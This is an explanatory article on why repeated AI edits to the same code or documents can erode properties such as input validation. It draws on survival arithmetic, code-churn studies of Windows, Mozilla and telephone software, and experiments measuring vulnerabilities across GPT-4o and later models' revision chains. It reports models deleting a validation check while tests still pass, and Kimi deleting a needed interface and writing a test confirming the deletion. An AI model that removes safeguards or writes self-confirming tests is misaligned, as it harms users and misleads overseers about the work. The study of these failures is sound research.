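# Why repeated AI editing of the same artifact can erode properties that held at the start

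## What does it mean for an edited artifact to lose a property?

Language models now revise the same programs and documents many times. A user asks for a change, the model makes it, and the next change starts from the result. Even if each change does what the user asked, the sequence may not preserve things that were right at the start and that nobody asked the model to touch. Software engineers have long asked whether this happens in heavily changed code. It matters for safety because some of the things at risk are safeguards, such as input checks, permission checks and limits on what a program may do.

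In an invented example, a small web application stores usernames, and a function rejects any name that is too long or contains control characters before it reaches the database. A developer asks a model to "simplify the code", and the model removes the function and the line that calls it. The program is now shorter and still stores names. Every test passes because the tests use only ordinary names such as "maria", but the program no longer validates anything. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) documents a real deletion of this kind that two widely used security scanners did not flag.

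The *artifact* is the thing being edited, which here is the program. It could also be a configuration file, a contract or an agent's own notes. A *property* is something true of the artifact that should survive editing, such as "the program checks every username" or, for a set of accounts, "all amounts are correct". An *edit round* is one request and the change the model makes in response. A *chain* is a sequence of rounds on one artifact, each starting from the previous round's result. An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop with tools, so it can read and change files and run code.

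A *defect* is a fault in the code that makes it behave wrongly, and a *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker can exploit. Whether the missing username check is a vulnerability depends on what the rest of the program does with the name. Security scanners use *static analysis*, which automatically inspects code for known bad patterns without running it. Deleting a function may leave no bad pattern for a scanner to match. *Latent degradation* is the loss of a protective element that no scanner rule detects.

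A *regression* is a behaviour or check that passed before an edit and fails after it. Counting regressions requires a check to run, and the username tests would show no regressions. Evaluators therefore often use *hidden tests*, which they run themselves and the agent never sees. An agent's own tests are a weak substitute. In one case from *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark of code clean-up tasks, the model Kimi deleted an interface that the program still needed and wrote a test to confirm that it was gone. That test passed, but a test file that had passed before the clean-up failed. Hidden tests cover only what the evaluator thought to check, so a count of regressions is usually a lower bound on the properties lost.

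### Properties that nobody wrote down

Programmers use the word *invariant* for a condition that must hold every time a program reaches a given point. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, observed that programmers usually leave these conditions implicit, which makes it easy to introduce errors when changing code. Their tool, Daikon, runs a program on many inputs and lists the relationships that held every time.

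One of their first trials used a program that sums an array of numbers, taken from a textbook that derives programs from formal specifications. The program receives the array and a number n, and it gives the intended total only if n equals the array's length. The written specification required only that n not be negative, even though the textbook's method relies on stating such conditions. Daikon reported the missing condition after 100 runs on random arrays. The condition held because callers passed in the right length. If a later edit to the calling code passed in a smaller number, the program would sum only part of the array and still satisfy its written specification.

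Tests leave similar gaps. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) took 21 open-source Java projects, emptied one method (a named block of code) at a time, and reran each project's tests. For 2,540 of the 28,808 methods they analysed, or 9%, no test failed, although the tests ran every one of those methods. The share ranged from 1% to 46% across projects. One of the methods is much like the username check: it raises an error when a caller supplies fewer than two arguments. Six tests run it, but all supply enough arguments, so none fails when the check is removed. The tests do fail if the method is changed to always raise the error. Tests of ordinary use can therefore detect that a check has become too strict, but not that it has been removed.

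Some gaps of this kind are not oversights. When the researchers reviewed 101 such methods with the developers, the developers thought only 30 were worth the effort of better testing.

The request could also state the property, but "simplify the code" does not mention validation. Models often satisfy unstated requirements. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 requirements for three writing and explanation tasks and left some out of each prompt. In 41.1% of cases, then-current models still met the omitted requirement more than 98% of the time. On average, though, omitting a requirement lowered compliance by 22.6%.

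An edit made for another purpose can remove an unwritten property because the code that maintains the property may look unnecessary from the evidence the model has. For example, a check that never rejects anything during testing behaves just like one that does nothing. Running the tests after each change can even concentrate the damage in untested behavior, because if an agent undoes every simplification that makes a test fail, only the deletions that no test catches remain.

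### The arithmetic of breaking and repair

Suppose each edit breaks a given property with probability b, and nothing ever restores it. The property survives one edit with probability 1 − b, and it survives n edits with probability

(1 − b)^n.

If each edit has a 3% chance of breaking a property (b = 0.03), the property has a 54% chance of surviving 20 edits. Half of such properties are lost within about 23 edits.

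The same formula explains why two studies of the same edits can report very different numbers. Suppose an artifact has ten properties that break independently, each at a tenth of that rate (b = 0.003). After 20 edits, a study that tracks one property will find it intact in 94% of artifacts, while a study that counts only artifacts with all ten intact will report 55%.

Edits can also mend things. A user complains, or the agent comes across the gap, and a later round puts the check back. Let r be the probability that a round restores a property that was broken when the round began. If a share p of the properties is intact before a round, the share intact afterwards is

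(1 − b)p + r(1 − p).

The first term is the intact properties that stay intact, and the second is the broken ones that come back. The share stops changing once losses, bp, equal gains, r(1 − p). That happens at

r/(b + r),

which is 87% for b = 0.03 and r = 0.2, and 50% for b = 0.03 and r = 0.03. Writing L for this long-run share, an artifact that starts fully intact has L + (1 − L)(1 − b − r)^n of its properties left after n rounds. For b = 0.03 this gives:

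| Edit rounds | No repair | r = 0.03 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| 10 | 74% | 77% | 88% |
| 20 | 54% | 65% | 87% |
| 100 | 5% | 50% | 87% |
| Long run | 0% | 50% | 87% |

Damage builds up in every column at first. How far it goes depends on the ratio of the repair rate to the break rate, so halving both rates slows the decline but doesn't change where it ends. Keeping 95% of properties in the long run takes a repair rate 19 times the break rate. At b = 0.03, even repairing every broken property in the next round keeps only 97%. A short experiment can show little about the long run. After five rounds the first two columns differ by one percentage point, although one is heading for zero and the other for 50%.

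*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for a related problem, in which a model answers a question and then revises its answer several times. The paper estimates from a single round of revision the chance that a right answer stays right (1 − b here) and the chance that a wrong one becomes right (r). The predicted curve closely matched measured accuracy over five rounds in tests with eight models and eight datasets. These were older models, and each round repeated the same question, whereas the request in an edit chain usually changes each time.

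Repeated revision improved accuracy in that setting because the model began below the long-run share and climbed towards it. When all of an artifact's properties hold at the start, the share that holds can only fall. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) similarly notes that when answers are mostly right to begin with, a small rate of harm can cancel a much larger rate of recovery. For example, with 95 of 100 properties intact, a break rate of 0.03 breaks about three of them in the next round, while a repair rate of 0.2 restores one.

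### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Both formulas assume constant rates and independent edits, meaning that a break in one round doesn't change the chance of a break in the next. Neither assumption is reliable in practice.

Some properties are more fragile than others. Suppose half of them break with probability 0.10 per edit and the other half with probability 0.01. The fragile ones tend to break first, so the average break rate among the surviving properties falls from 5.5% in the first edit to 2.2% in the twenty-first, even though each property's own break rate stays the same. After 20 edits, 47% of the properties survive, whereas a constant 5.5% break rate would leave 32%.

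This effect has already complicated a debate about how agents fail on long tasks. Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute of work the task would take a human, and concluded in 2026 that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves Ord relied on cannot establish this decline, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same shape. Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. Zhao studies task length, but the same problem arises when plotting surviving properties against edit rounds.

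Errors that lead to further errors have the opposite effect. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares ten models on tasks of increasing length. Average success dropped from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones. For most of the models, this drop was steeper than a constant risk per step predicts, which is consistent with agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. Success then levelled off at just over 50% on the longest tasks.

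*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested the survival formula directly on edit chains. Ten agents each worked through 280 chains of 20 requests in real Python projects, and hidden tests recorded when each chain first failed, either because the agent did a request wrongly or because it caused a regression. The formula worked well up to the first failure. With a constant failure rate per request, it predicted the share of chains with no failure to within 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points, always slightly too high.

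The rates do not stay constant after the first failure. The next request failed about twice as often on broken code as on clean code, partly because harder requests tend to follow a failure. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again, mostly within one or two requests. The repair rate r therefore falls close to zero soon after a break, and the share of properties that hold no longer levels off as it would if r were constant. Suppose agents repair a quarter of breaks almost at once and never repair the rest. The survival formula then applies again, with b reduced by a quarter. At b = 0.03, roughly 63% of properties survive 20 edits and 10% survive 100. With a constant repair rate of 0.2, the share would level off at 87%.

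### Artifact, agent and weights

When results get worse along a chain of edits, saying that "the AI" is degrading confuses damage to the artifact with changes in the agent or the model. Damage to the artifact is in the file, so it passes to whoever opens the file next, whether a person or a different model. *Agent drift* is a change in the agent's own aims, instructions or notes during long work. The model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds to a given text. Editing does not change the weights, so the model in round 20 is the same as in round 1 but is given a different text.

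A provider can, however, replace one version of a model with another in the middle of a chain. Experimenters can guard against this by requesting a dated release, as Chen and colleagues did with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Replacing the version can substantially affect properties that nobody stated. In their study of unstated requirements, Yang and colleagues found that the August 2024 release of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May release to produce skimmable text.

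An experimenter can separate artifact damage from agent drift by resetting one and keeping the other. Cuadron and Gupta took code with an undetected failure in it and issued the next request either in the same conversation or in a fresh one with no memory of the earlier work. The problem in these chains lay mostly in the code. Starting a fresh conversation did not help, and changed the failure rate on that request by between −1.2 and +4.1 percentage points across three models. Starting from correct code did appear to help. Agents given the human developers' version failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often, although for one of the three models in that comparison the difference was within sampling error.

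An agent's saved notes belong on both sides of this division. They are an artifact while the agent rewrites them, and can lose a property like any other file. Once the agent reads them back and acts on them, the loss also changes the agent.

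## Does heavily changed human code have more defects, and is the changing to blame?

If every edit has some chance of breaking a property, code that people have edited heavily should contain more defects than code they have left alone. In most of the systems researchers have examined, it does. It is harder to show that the editing caused the defects, because programmers choose to edit code that is faulty, important or unfinished. Most of the studies below count defects of any kind, but two studies of Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, count vulnerabilities.

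### Churn in Windows Server 2003

Nagappan and Ball (2005), in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, compared Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 with its first service pack, a bundle of updates. The code had 44.97 million lines in 96,189 files, which compile into 2,465 binaries (the program and library files that a computer runs). Microsoft recorded defects by binary, so Nagappan and Ball calculated the *defect density* of each binary in the service pack, or its defects per thousand lines of code.

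Nagappan and Ball took the churn between the two releases from the version control system, which stores each saved version of a file. This gave them absolute figures, such as the number of lines added or changed and the number of separate changes. They divided these figures by one another, or by the size of the binary, to get eight relative measures.

| Measure | How it is computed | Rank correlation with defect density |
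|---|---|---|
| M1 | Lines added or changed ÷ total lines | 0.883 |
| M2 | Lines deleted ÷ total lines | 0.798 |
| M3 | Files changed ÷ total files | 0.868 |
| M4 | Number of changes ÷ files changed | 0.288 |
| M5 | Weeks that files were open for editing ÷ total files | 0.729 |
| M6 | Lines added, changed or deleted ÷ weeks open for editing | 0.374 |
| M7 | Lines added or changed ÷ lines deleted | 0.288 |
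| M8 | Lines added, changed or deleted ÷ number of changes | 0.262 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that sorting the binaries by the measure and by defect density gives the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. All eight correlations are positive, though half are weak.

Linear regressions then predicted each binary's defect density as a constant plus a weighted sum of its measures. R², the share of the variation in defect density that a regression accounts for, was 0.052 with the absolute measures and 0.811 with the eight relative measures. The share of deleted lines (M2) alone gave an R² of 0.592, and adding M3, M8 and M1 raised it to 0.802, so the other four measures added almost nothing.

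A model can fit quirks of the data it was built on, so Nagappan and Ball also built one from 1,645 randomly chosen binaries and used it to predict the defect densities of the other 820. Predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.929, and three more random splits gave correlations from 0.892 to 0.931. Because all the binaries belong to one release, the test does not show that the same weights would work for the next version of Windows or for another company's code.

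A separate model classified binaries as fault-prone or not. A binary counted as fault-prone unless its defect density fell below the lower end of a confidence interval around the average. The model classified 89.0% of binaries correctly, but this figure is hard to judge because the paper does not report how many were fault-prone. If 80% belonged to one group, always guessing that group would be right 80% of the time.

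### Equal churn in a small and a large component

An example makes the gap between 0.052 and 0.811 less surprising. If developers add or change 1,000 lines in both a 2,000-line component and a 200,000-line component, absolute churn is the same, but relative churn (M1) is 50% in the small component and 0.5% in the large one.

Now assume that developers introduce one defect for every 200 lines they add or change. Each component gains five defects. The small one has 2.5 defects per thousand lines and the large one has 0.025. Absolute churn cannot predict this hundredfold difference in density, because it is the same for both. Relative churn predicts it exactly. If C is the number of lines added or changed, L the total number of lines and k the number of defects per churned line, then

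defect density = kC / L = k × M1.

The same numbers can arise even if editing does no harm. If every edit was perfect and each component already contained five defects, relative churn would still be 50% and 0.5%, and the densities would still be 2.5 and 0.025. Dividing two quantities by the same number makes them rise and fall together when that number varies. M1, M2 and defect density all have lines of code as their denominator, so differences in size could account for part of the R² of 0.811. M3 has the number of files as its denominator and correlates almost as strongly, but a binary with many files usually has many lines too.

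M4, the average number of changes per changed file, is the closest measure in the table to repeated editing of the same artifact. Its correlation with defect density is only 0.288.

Absolute churn is a better predictor when the outcome is a count. In *Using Software Dependencies and Churn Metrics to Predict Field Failures*, Nagappan and Ball (2007) measured churn in 2,075 binaries between Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003, and counted each binary's failures in the six months after release. The number of changes to a binary had a rank correlation of 0.642 with its failures. Size may explain part of this correlation, because large binaries have more room for both changes and failures, and the model did not include size.

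The 2007 paper also looked at *dependencies*, the places where one piece of code uses another. If component B changes a lot, developers may have to change component A, which calls it, to keep the two compatible. A mistake there can cause a failure in code that nobody set out to edit. Binaries that made more calls per dependency within their own component had more churn, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.54, though the paper calls this link "purely a correlation". Dependencies and churn together gave an R² of 0.629 for the number of failures.

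### The link in other systems

*Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (Graves, Karr and colleagues, 2000) examined part of a telephone switching system, with 1.5 million lines in 80 modules (groups of related files), which developers had changed roughly 130,000 times. It used only what was known on 31 March 1994 to predict how many faults each module would have over the following two years. The number of past changes was a good predictor. Once that number was included, the module's length added nothing, so size does not explain the link between changes and faults. The number of different developers who had worked on a module did not improve the predictions either.

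In their best model, every past change adds to the expected number of faults, and larger and more recent changes add more. A change's contribution falls by about half each year, so one made three years ago counts about an eighth as much as a similar one made today.

The link is weaker and less regular in the five open-source Java systems that D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes (2010) studied in *An Extensive Comparison of Bug Prediction Approaches*. They predicted how many defects users and developers would report in each class (a unit of Java code) in the six months after a release. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual defect counts for four of the 25 or so predictors they tried.

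| Predictor | Eclipse JDT | Mylyn | Equinox | Eclipse PDE | Lucene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 0.364 | 0.099 | 0.548 | 0.245 | 0.296 |
| Lines of code | 0.380 | 0.222 | 0.475 | 0.250 | 0.172 |
| Past bug fixes | 0.410 | 0.159 | 0.492 | 0.279 | 0.377 |
| Weighted churn of code metrics | 0.419 | 0.279 | 0.560 | 0.278 | 0.285 |

These values are far below the 0.929 for Windows, though the tasks differ. A class is much smaller than a binary, most classes have no defects, and the outcome is a defect count that isn't divided by size. The number of changes predicted defects better than code length in only two of the five systems, which does not match the result of the telephone study.

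The last row uses a finer measure of churn. Every two weeks, D'Ambros and colleagues measured 17 features of each class, such as its number of methods, and added up how much each feature had changed. The weighted version counts each change as 1 plus a hundredth of its size. Ten changes of one unit score 10.1 and one change of ten units scores 1.1, so the measure mostly reflects how often a class changed. It gave better predictions than the unweighted version in four of the five systems.

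A longer follow-up, *Evaluating Defect Prediction Approaches*, by D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes, measured how well each kind of information separates defective classes from clean ones, scored as the chance that a randomly chosen defective class ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Change history had a median score of 0.891, and features of the current code alone had 0.875. When a standard statistical model could choose from all the measures, it picked at least one feature of the current code in 9.4 of 10 runs on average, against 6.4 for change history. So much of the information that churn provides about a class is also available from its current code.

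### Hard, busy or already faulty

Churn can predict defects even if no change causes one. Suppose a difficult module has 40 faults and an easy one has 4. Developers find half the faults in each and fix them perfectly, with one change per fault. The difficult module then has 20 changes and 20 remaining faults, and the easy one has 2 changes and 2 remaining faults. The number of changes predicts the number of remaining faults exactly, even though every change removed a fault and twice as many would remain without the changes.

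Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Graves and colleagues found it hard to beat a very simple baseline model, which predicts a module's future faults as a constant multiple of its past ones. A model using the number of changes roughly matched it only after they added the average age of the code. In four of the five Java systems, past bug fixes predicted future defects better than the number of changes did. Churn may therefore predict defects partly because it shows which code has always had faults.

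Another possibility is that some modules are used or tested more than others, so people report more of their faults and developers change them more often. Graves and colleagues had no data on testing effort. They argued that heavy testing should have left a module with fewer faults afterwards, whereas modules with many past faults kept having many. This counts against a single burst of testing as the explanation, but not against heavy use or testing that continues for years.

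*Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) treats change as a cause of decay and churn as a symptom. It defines code as decayed if changing it costs more, takes longer or produces a worse result than it should. Decayed code can still be correct. One example is telephone software whose designers assumed that every subscriber's phone stayed in one place. Supporting mobile phones therefore required difficult changes, which made later changes harder.

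If this is right, the break rate b from the survival formula rises as edits accumulate, and a chain loses properties faster in later rounds. Eick and colleagues described the evidence from 15 years of changes to telephone switching software as "mixed, but on the whole persuasive". They found hints that maintenance done purely to keep code easy to change slows the decay. Three of them also worked on the fault-prediction study, and both papers study such software, so the two should not count as independent confirmations.

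### Fixes that introduce new faults

Tracing a defect back to the change that introduced it avoids much of this difficulty. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes to released versions of Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial operating system. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were incorrect and affected users. The figure was 39% for fixes to concurrency bugs, which arise when several parts of a program run at the same time. Developers who had never touched the files before made 27% of the incorrect fixes, but without their share of the correct fixes, we can't tell whether they were more likely to make mistakes.

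A bug fix can fail to solve the original problem, or it can add a new defect. According to a blog post, *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), the software researcher Capers Jones said that roughly 7% of fixes add a new defect, rising above 20% in very complex and poorly structured applications. The new defect may need its own fix, which can break something else. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examined sequences in which fixing one regression introduces the next.

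The arithmetic of these sequences is simple. Let f be the average number of new defects per fix. Clearing 100 known defects, along with all the defects that the fixes add, takes

100 + 100f + 100f² + … = 100 / (1 − f)

fixes. This comes to about 108 fixes at Jones's 7% and 125 at 20%. As f approaches 1 the number grows without limit. Graves and colleagues describe the same threshold, at which each further change adds one fault on average and the system becomes unmanageable.

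By these figures, fixing bugs is well worth doing, and most churn from bug fixes should lower the number of defects. But the figures are based on someone finding every new defect. If f is 0.2 and developers find only half of the new defects, they make about 111 fixes, and the total falls from 100 defects to about 11 that nobody knows of. Each of those 11 is in something that worked before the fixing began. A project's overall defect count can therefore fall steadily while the project loses properties that held at the start.

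### Vulnerabilities traced to a change

*An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) studies this process in Mozilla's security vulnerabilities. Mozilla's developers use a tool that searches old versions of the browser for the change after which a problem first appears, and a developer then confirms the match. This is closer to causal evidence than any correlation above, because the version just before the change serves as the comparison. The change could still have exposed an older fault without creating it.

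The researchers found 187 vulnerabilities that Mozilla had linked to an earlier change in this way. Bug fixes had introduced 78 of them, enhancements such as new features had introduced 77, and tasks such as reorganising code had introduced 28. The other four had no label. So more than half came from work other than fixing defects, which makes it harder to argue that churn and defects go together only because faulty code needs more fixes.

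Braz and colleagues then examined the 78 flaws that came from bug fixes, 72 fixes in all. Only five of the 72 bug reports included a concern about the security effects of the fix, although the reports had a median of 17 comments. The study has no comparison group of harmless fixes, so it cannot show that more discussion would have helped. Nearly half of the fixes, 34, involved restructuring code, such as moving a function between modules or removing duplicate code. The most common flaw was using memory after the program had released it. Eleven of the 116 flaws resemble the missing username check from the earlier example: in seven, the code copied data without checking its size, and in four, it did not validate input properly.

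All of these changes had passed Mozilla's own checks. Users reported 30 of the vulnerabilities, and dynamic analysis tools, which monitor a program while it runs, found 24. Crashes and failed internal checks revealed most of the rest. One of the user-reported vulnerabilities had been in the code for seven years.

Braz and colleagues also interviewed five experienced Mozilla developers, who described reviews, automated tests and static analysis. One explained why developers may deliberately leave a security property out of the tests, saying that a public test for a particular vulnerability would "paint a target on the change" for attackers. In such cases the programmers know the property well, but no public test would fail if a later edit broke it.

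### Fast and slow versions of Firefox

If changing code were the main source of vulnerabilities, software that changes quickly should have many more of them. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) tested this on Firefox, which Mozilla maintained in two versions side by side. The rapid version came out every six weeks with new features, and each release changed about 10% of the code. The extended version stayed the same for about a year except for security patches. An average rapid release added 290,000 lines, compared with 4,700 for an average update to the extended version.

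Over the same period, people disclosed 465 vulnerabilities in the rapid version and 420 in the extended one. All 420 affected both versions, so they must have been in the older code that the two shared. Clark and colleagues report that Ozment and Schechter found a similar pattern in the operating system OpenBSD, where most vulnerabilities dated from the code the study began with.

These counts include only the vulnerabilities that people found, and finding them takes time. Of the 35 that originated in version 19 of the rapid Firefox, 70% came to light only when version 21 was out, 12 weeks later. Clark and colleagues think attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code, and that frequent changes keep forcing them to start over. If so, new code could be more vulnerable than old code and still be exploited less. They also cite Almossawi's separate analysis of Firefox, where ordinary defects per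 line held steady over the first five rapid releases but had doubled by the twelfth version.

The telephone study found that a module whose code was a year older on average had about a third fewer ordinary faults than a similar younger one. This is compatible with the Firefox result. Ordinary use exposes ordinary faults and developers remove them, so code improves with age, but a vulnerability may have no effect until someone looks for it, as with the seven-year-old one at Mozilla. The Firefox result is therefore evidence that rapid change did not cause a visible surge in vulnerabilities within the period studied, but it is much weaker evidence about how many the changes left behind.

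### What to expect when a model does the editing

On this evidence, changing code causes some of its defects, but an unknown part of the correlation comes from code that was already difficult or faulty. A chain of AI edits should therefore do some damage even when the artifact starts out correct. The R² of 0.811 from Windows doesn't measure how much, so the rates per fix are a better basis for an estimate. If models were about as careful as the programmers behind Jones's figures, between 7% and 20% of their fixes would add a defect. The chance of losing one particular property would be much lower, since the new defect could be anywhere.

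When comparing artifacts, relative churn suggests that a short configuration file that a model keeps rewriting is at greater risk, for its size, than a large program that gets the same number of new lines. Within a single chain of edits, the artifact's size may hardly change, so the number of rounds and the amount each round alters matter instead. The findings from human code conflict on which of the two matters more. In the Java results, the frequency of changes mattered more than their size, whereas in Windows the number of changes per file was one of the weakest measures. An experiment could separate the two by having a model make the same total change in one round or in twenty.

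Ordinary version control records may also miss most rounds of editing. Nagappan and Ball noted in 2005 that churn figures don't capture several overlapping edits made between two saved versions. An agent can rewrite a function many times before saving a version, so an experimenter has to log each round directly.

The largest difference between the two settings is how much time passes between changes. In the telephone system, the effect of a change faded by half each year, presumably because people ran into the faults and had them fixed. Taken literally, that rate means 20 equal changes made a month apart carry about as much risk at the end as 12 fresh ones. Twenty changes made in one afternoon carry the risk of all 20, since nobody has used the intermediate versions. Agents are unlikely to make up for the missing users, since they rarely repaired older breaks in Cuadron and Gupta's chains.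 A long chain of AI edits put straight into use is therefore likely to contain more undiscovered damage than human code with the same churn.

Review helps only if the reviewer looks for the property at risk. Mozilla had designated reviewers for each part of its code, but the 72 fixes still passed review. Tools that detect memory misuse while the program runs caught a good number of the resulting vulnerabilities without anyone having to suspect a particular change. Mozilla (2010) proposed a similar check after finding that its security fixes had broken websites. A security fix should not change how a site looks, so a tool that compares the site's appearance before and after the fix can flag the damage automatically. An edit chain allows the same kind of check after every round, on any behaviour the request gave the model no reason to change.

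## Does code become less secure when a model revises it round after round?

Two experiments found that vulnerabilities build up when GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, revises code repeatedly. Researchers started with programs that had no known vulnerabilities, asked for one revision after another, and counted the vulnerabilities as they appeared. Researchers who study human code have to work backwards from old records instead. The larger study then tested three later models, counting only serious vulnerabilities, and found a much smaller effect. In these experiments, the model received no test results or scanner warnings between rounds, so it had to detect any damage by itself.

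### Ten programs and four kinds of request

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten secure C and Java programs. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four kinds of prompt, which asked for new features, more efficiency, better security or unspecified improvement. This produced 40 chains of revisions and 400 revised versions.

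Versions from the early rounds averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities, those from the middle rounds 4.7, and those from the late rounds 6.2. There were 158 vulnerabilities in total under the feature prompts and 38 under the security prompts. Asking for security therefore seems to help a great deal, but programs that started out secure still gained vulnerabilities when the prompts asked for it.

The totals and the averages seem to be counted differently. Each kind of prompt produced 100 versions, so a total of 158 vulnerabilities would average fewer than two per version, well below the averages for the middle and late rounds. Presumably the totals include each vulnerability once, while the averages include it again in every version where it persists.

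Feature requests add code, so size may explain part of the rise from 2.1 to 6.2, though not the rise from zero. The number of vulnerabilities also correlated with the complexity of the code (r = 0.64, or about 41% of the variation). That may be only because both grew from round to round, so comparing simple and complex versions from the same round would be a better test of the link.

The experiment has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether programmers making the same 400 revisions would have done better.

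### The 37.6% increase

The study's headline result, stated in the abstract, is a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds. The rest of the paper does not show how this figure was calculated, and readers cannot check it because the paper reports critical vulnerabilities by type of prompt, not by round.

The baseline for the increase is also unclear. The starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the comparison must be with some later version. If that was the version after the first round, as it perhaps was, the figure leaves out any damage the first round did. Without the counts, we also can't tell how much evidence supports the figure, since a rise from 8 to 11 and a rise from 800 to 1,100 are both 37.5%.

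*Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), which studies AI repairs to the code that configures servers and networks, misreports the figure as an increase in vulnerabilities in general. That increase was much larger by Shukla and colleagues' own averages, with the mean rising 124% between the early and middle rounds. The averages are more useful than the figure, although they combine four kinds of prompt and all levels of severity.

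### Ninety-six chains with GPT-4o

Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a larger set of 24 Python and Java programs, which averaged 124 lines. Each program had defences against a particular danger. Some guarded against SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input, and others against requests for files outside a permitted folder. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under four kinds of request, and the researchers used the scanner Semgrep to count vulnerabilities of every severity.

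After ten rounds, 43.7% of the 96 chains had more vulnerabilities than at the start.

| Request | Chains with more vulnerabilities | Average churn (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 52.8% | 79.6 |
| Unspecified improvement | 44.5% | 60.5 |
| Better performance | 38.2% | 40.6 |
| Better security | 28.6% | 36.4 |

Feature requests did much more damage than security requests, as in the smaller study. But more than a quarter of the programs that GPT-4o was asked to make more secure had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds.

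The kinds of request that caused more churn also caused more damage. Among chains with the same kind of request, however, churn only weakly predicted which ones got worse, with correlations between 0.072 and 0.156. The kind of change seems to matter more than the number of lines changed, possibly because a new feature often accepts new input that needs its own checks, while an optimisation only has to preserve the existing checks.

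The four rates don't quite fit the study's design. If each kind of request had 24 chains, the overall rate would be the average of the four, 41.0%, but the reported rate is 43.7%. That overall rate matches 42 of 96 chains, but none of the four rates matches a whole number of chains out of 24. For example, 52.8% would be 12.7 chains and 28.6% would be 6.9. Groups of unequal size or repeated runs could explain the mismatch, but the paper mentions neither. With groups of about 24, a gap as wide as the one between feature and security requests would also appear by chance in nearly one experiment in ten. The ranking is more believable because two separate studies found that the same kinds of request had the highest and lowest rates.

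### Three later models and only serious vulnerabilities

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, running 96 chains for each model. This time they counted only vulnerabilities of critical or high severity.

| Model | Chains with more vulnerabilities | Mean change per program | Rounds in which the count rose |
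|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 | 3.4% |

The two experiments do not establish that later models are four to ten times safer than GPT-4o, because they differ in both the model tested and the severity of the vulnerabilities counted. The paper gives no separate count of serious vulnerabilities for GPT-4o and no count of all severities for the later models, so readers cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of counting only serious vulnerabilities.

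Severity alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose each chain gains new vulnerabilities at random, 0.575 on average, and loses none. The share of chains that gain at least one is then

1 − e^(−0.575) = 44%.

If one in six new vulnerabilities is critical or high, each chain gains an average of 0.096 vulnerabilities that serious. The share then falls to 9%, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both calculations.

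Although the averages are near zero, the models both added and removed vulnerabilities. For GPT-5-Nano, the count rose in 3.1% of rounds, or an average of 0.31 times per ten-round chain. Each rise adds at least one vulnerability, yet the average chain gained only 0.13, so GPT-5-Nano must also have removed at least 0.18 per chain. For DeepSeek-V3, the same calculation gives at least 0.47 removed. The repair rate r from the earlier arithmetic is therefore well above zero here. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's chains rarely repaired older breaks, but nobody asked them to, whereas a quarter of the chains here consist of requests to improve security.

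Like human bug fixes, AI revisions can do new damage even when the overall number of vulnerabilities falls. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's chains of revisions to database programs, the number of serious vulnerabilities fell by an average of 0.31 per program, but 18.8% of the chains ended with more than they began with.

Part of the disagreement between the studies may also come from their starting points. Shukla and colleagues started with code that had no known vulnerabilities, so their count could only rise. DeepSeek-V3 removed a net 0.88 serious vulnerabilities from the average database program, by Semgrep's count, so these programs must have averaged at least that many when the chains began. Some may have been false alarms, since the programs were supposed to have complete defences, but even then the count had room to fall.

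### What a scanner and a reviewer each count

Chen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, review the programs. It found more problems at the end than at the start in 42.5% of GPT-5-Nano's chains, 46.9% of DeepSeek-V3's and 52.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. These rates are 4 to 11 times the scanner's, which might suggest the scanner misses most of the damage.

Most of the difference arises because the reviewer and the security scanner count different things. The reviewer's figures cover reliability problems, such as unfinished methods, memory or files that the program doesn't release, and changes that break other code. The scanner does not look for most of these. In a separate set of 96 GPT-5-Nano chains, the reviewer counted only security problems and found an increase in 12 chains (12.5%), compared with 11 (11.5%) for the scanner. These may not be the same chains, because a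 reviewer can also notice latent degradation.

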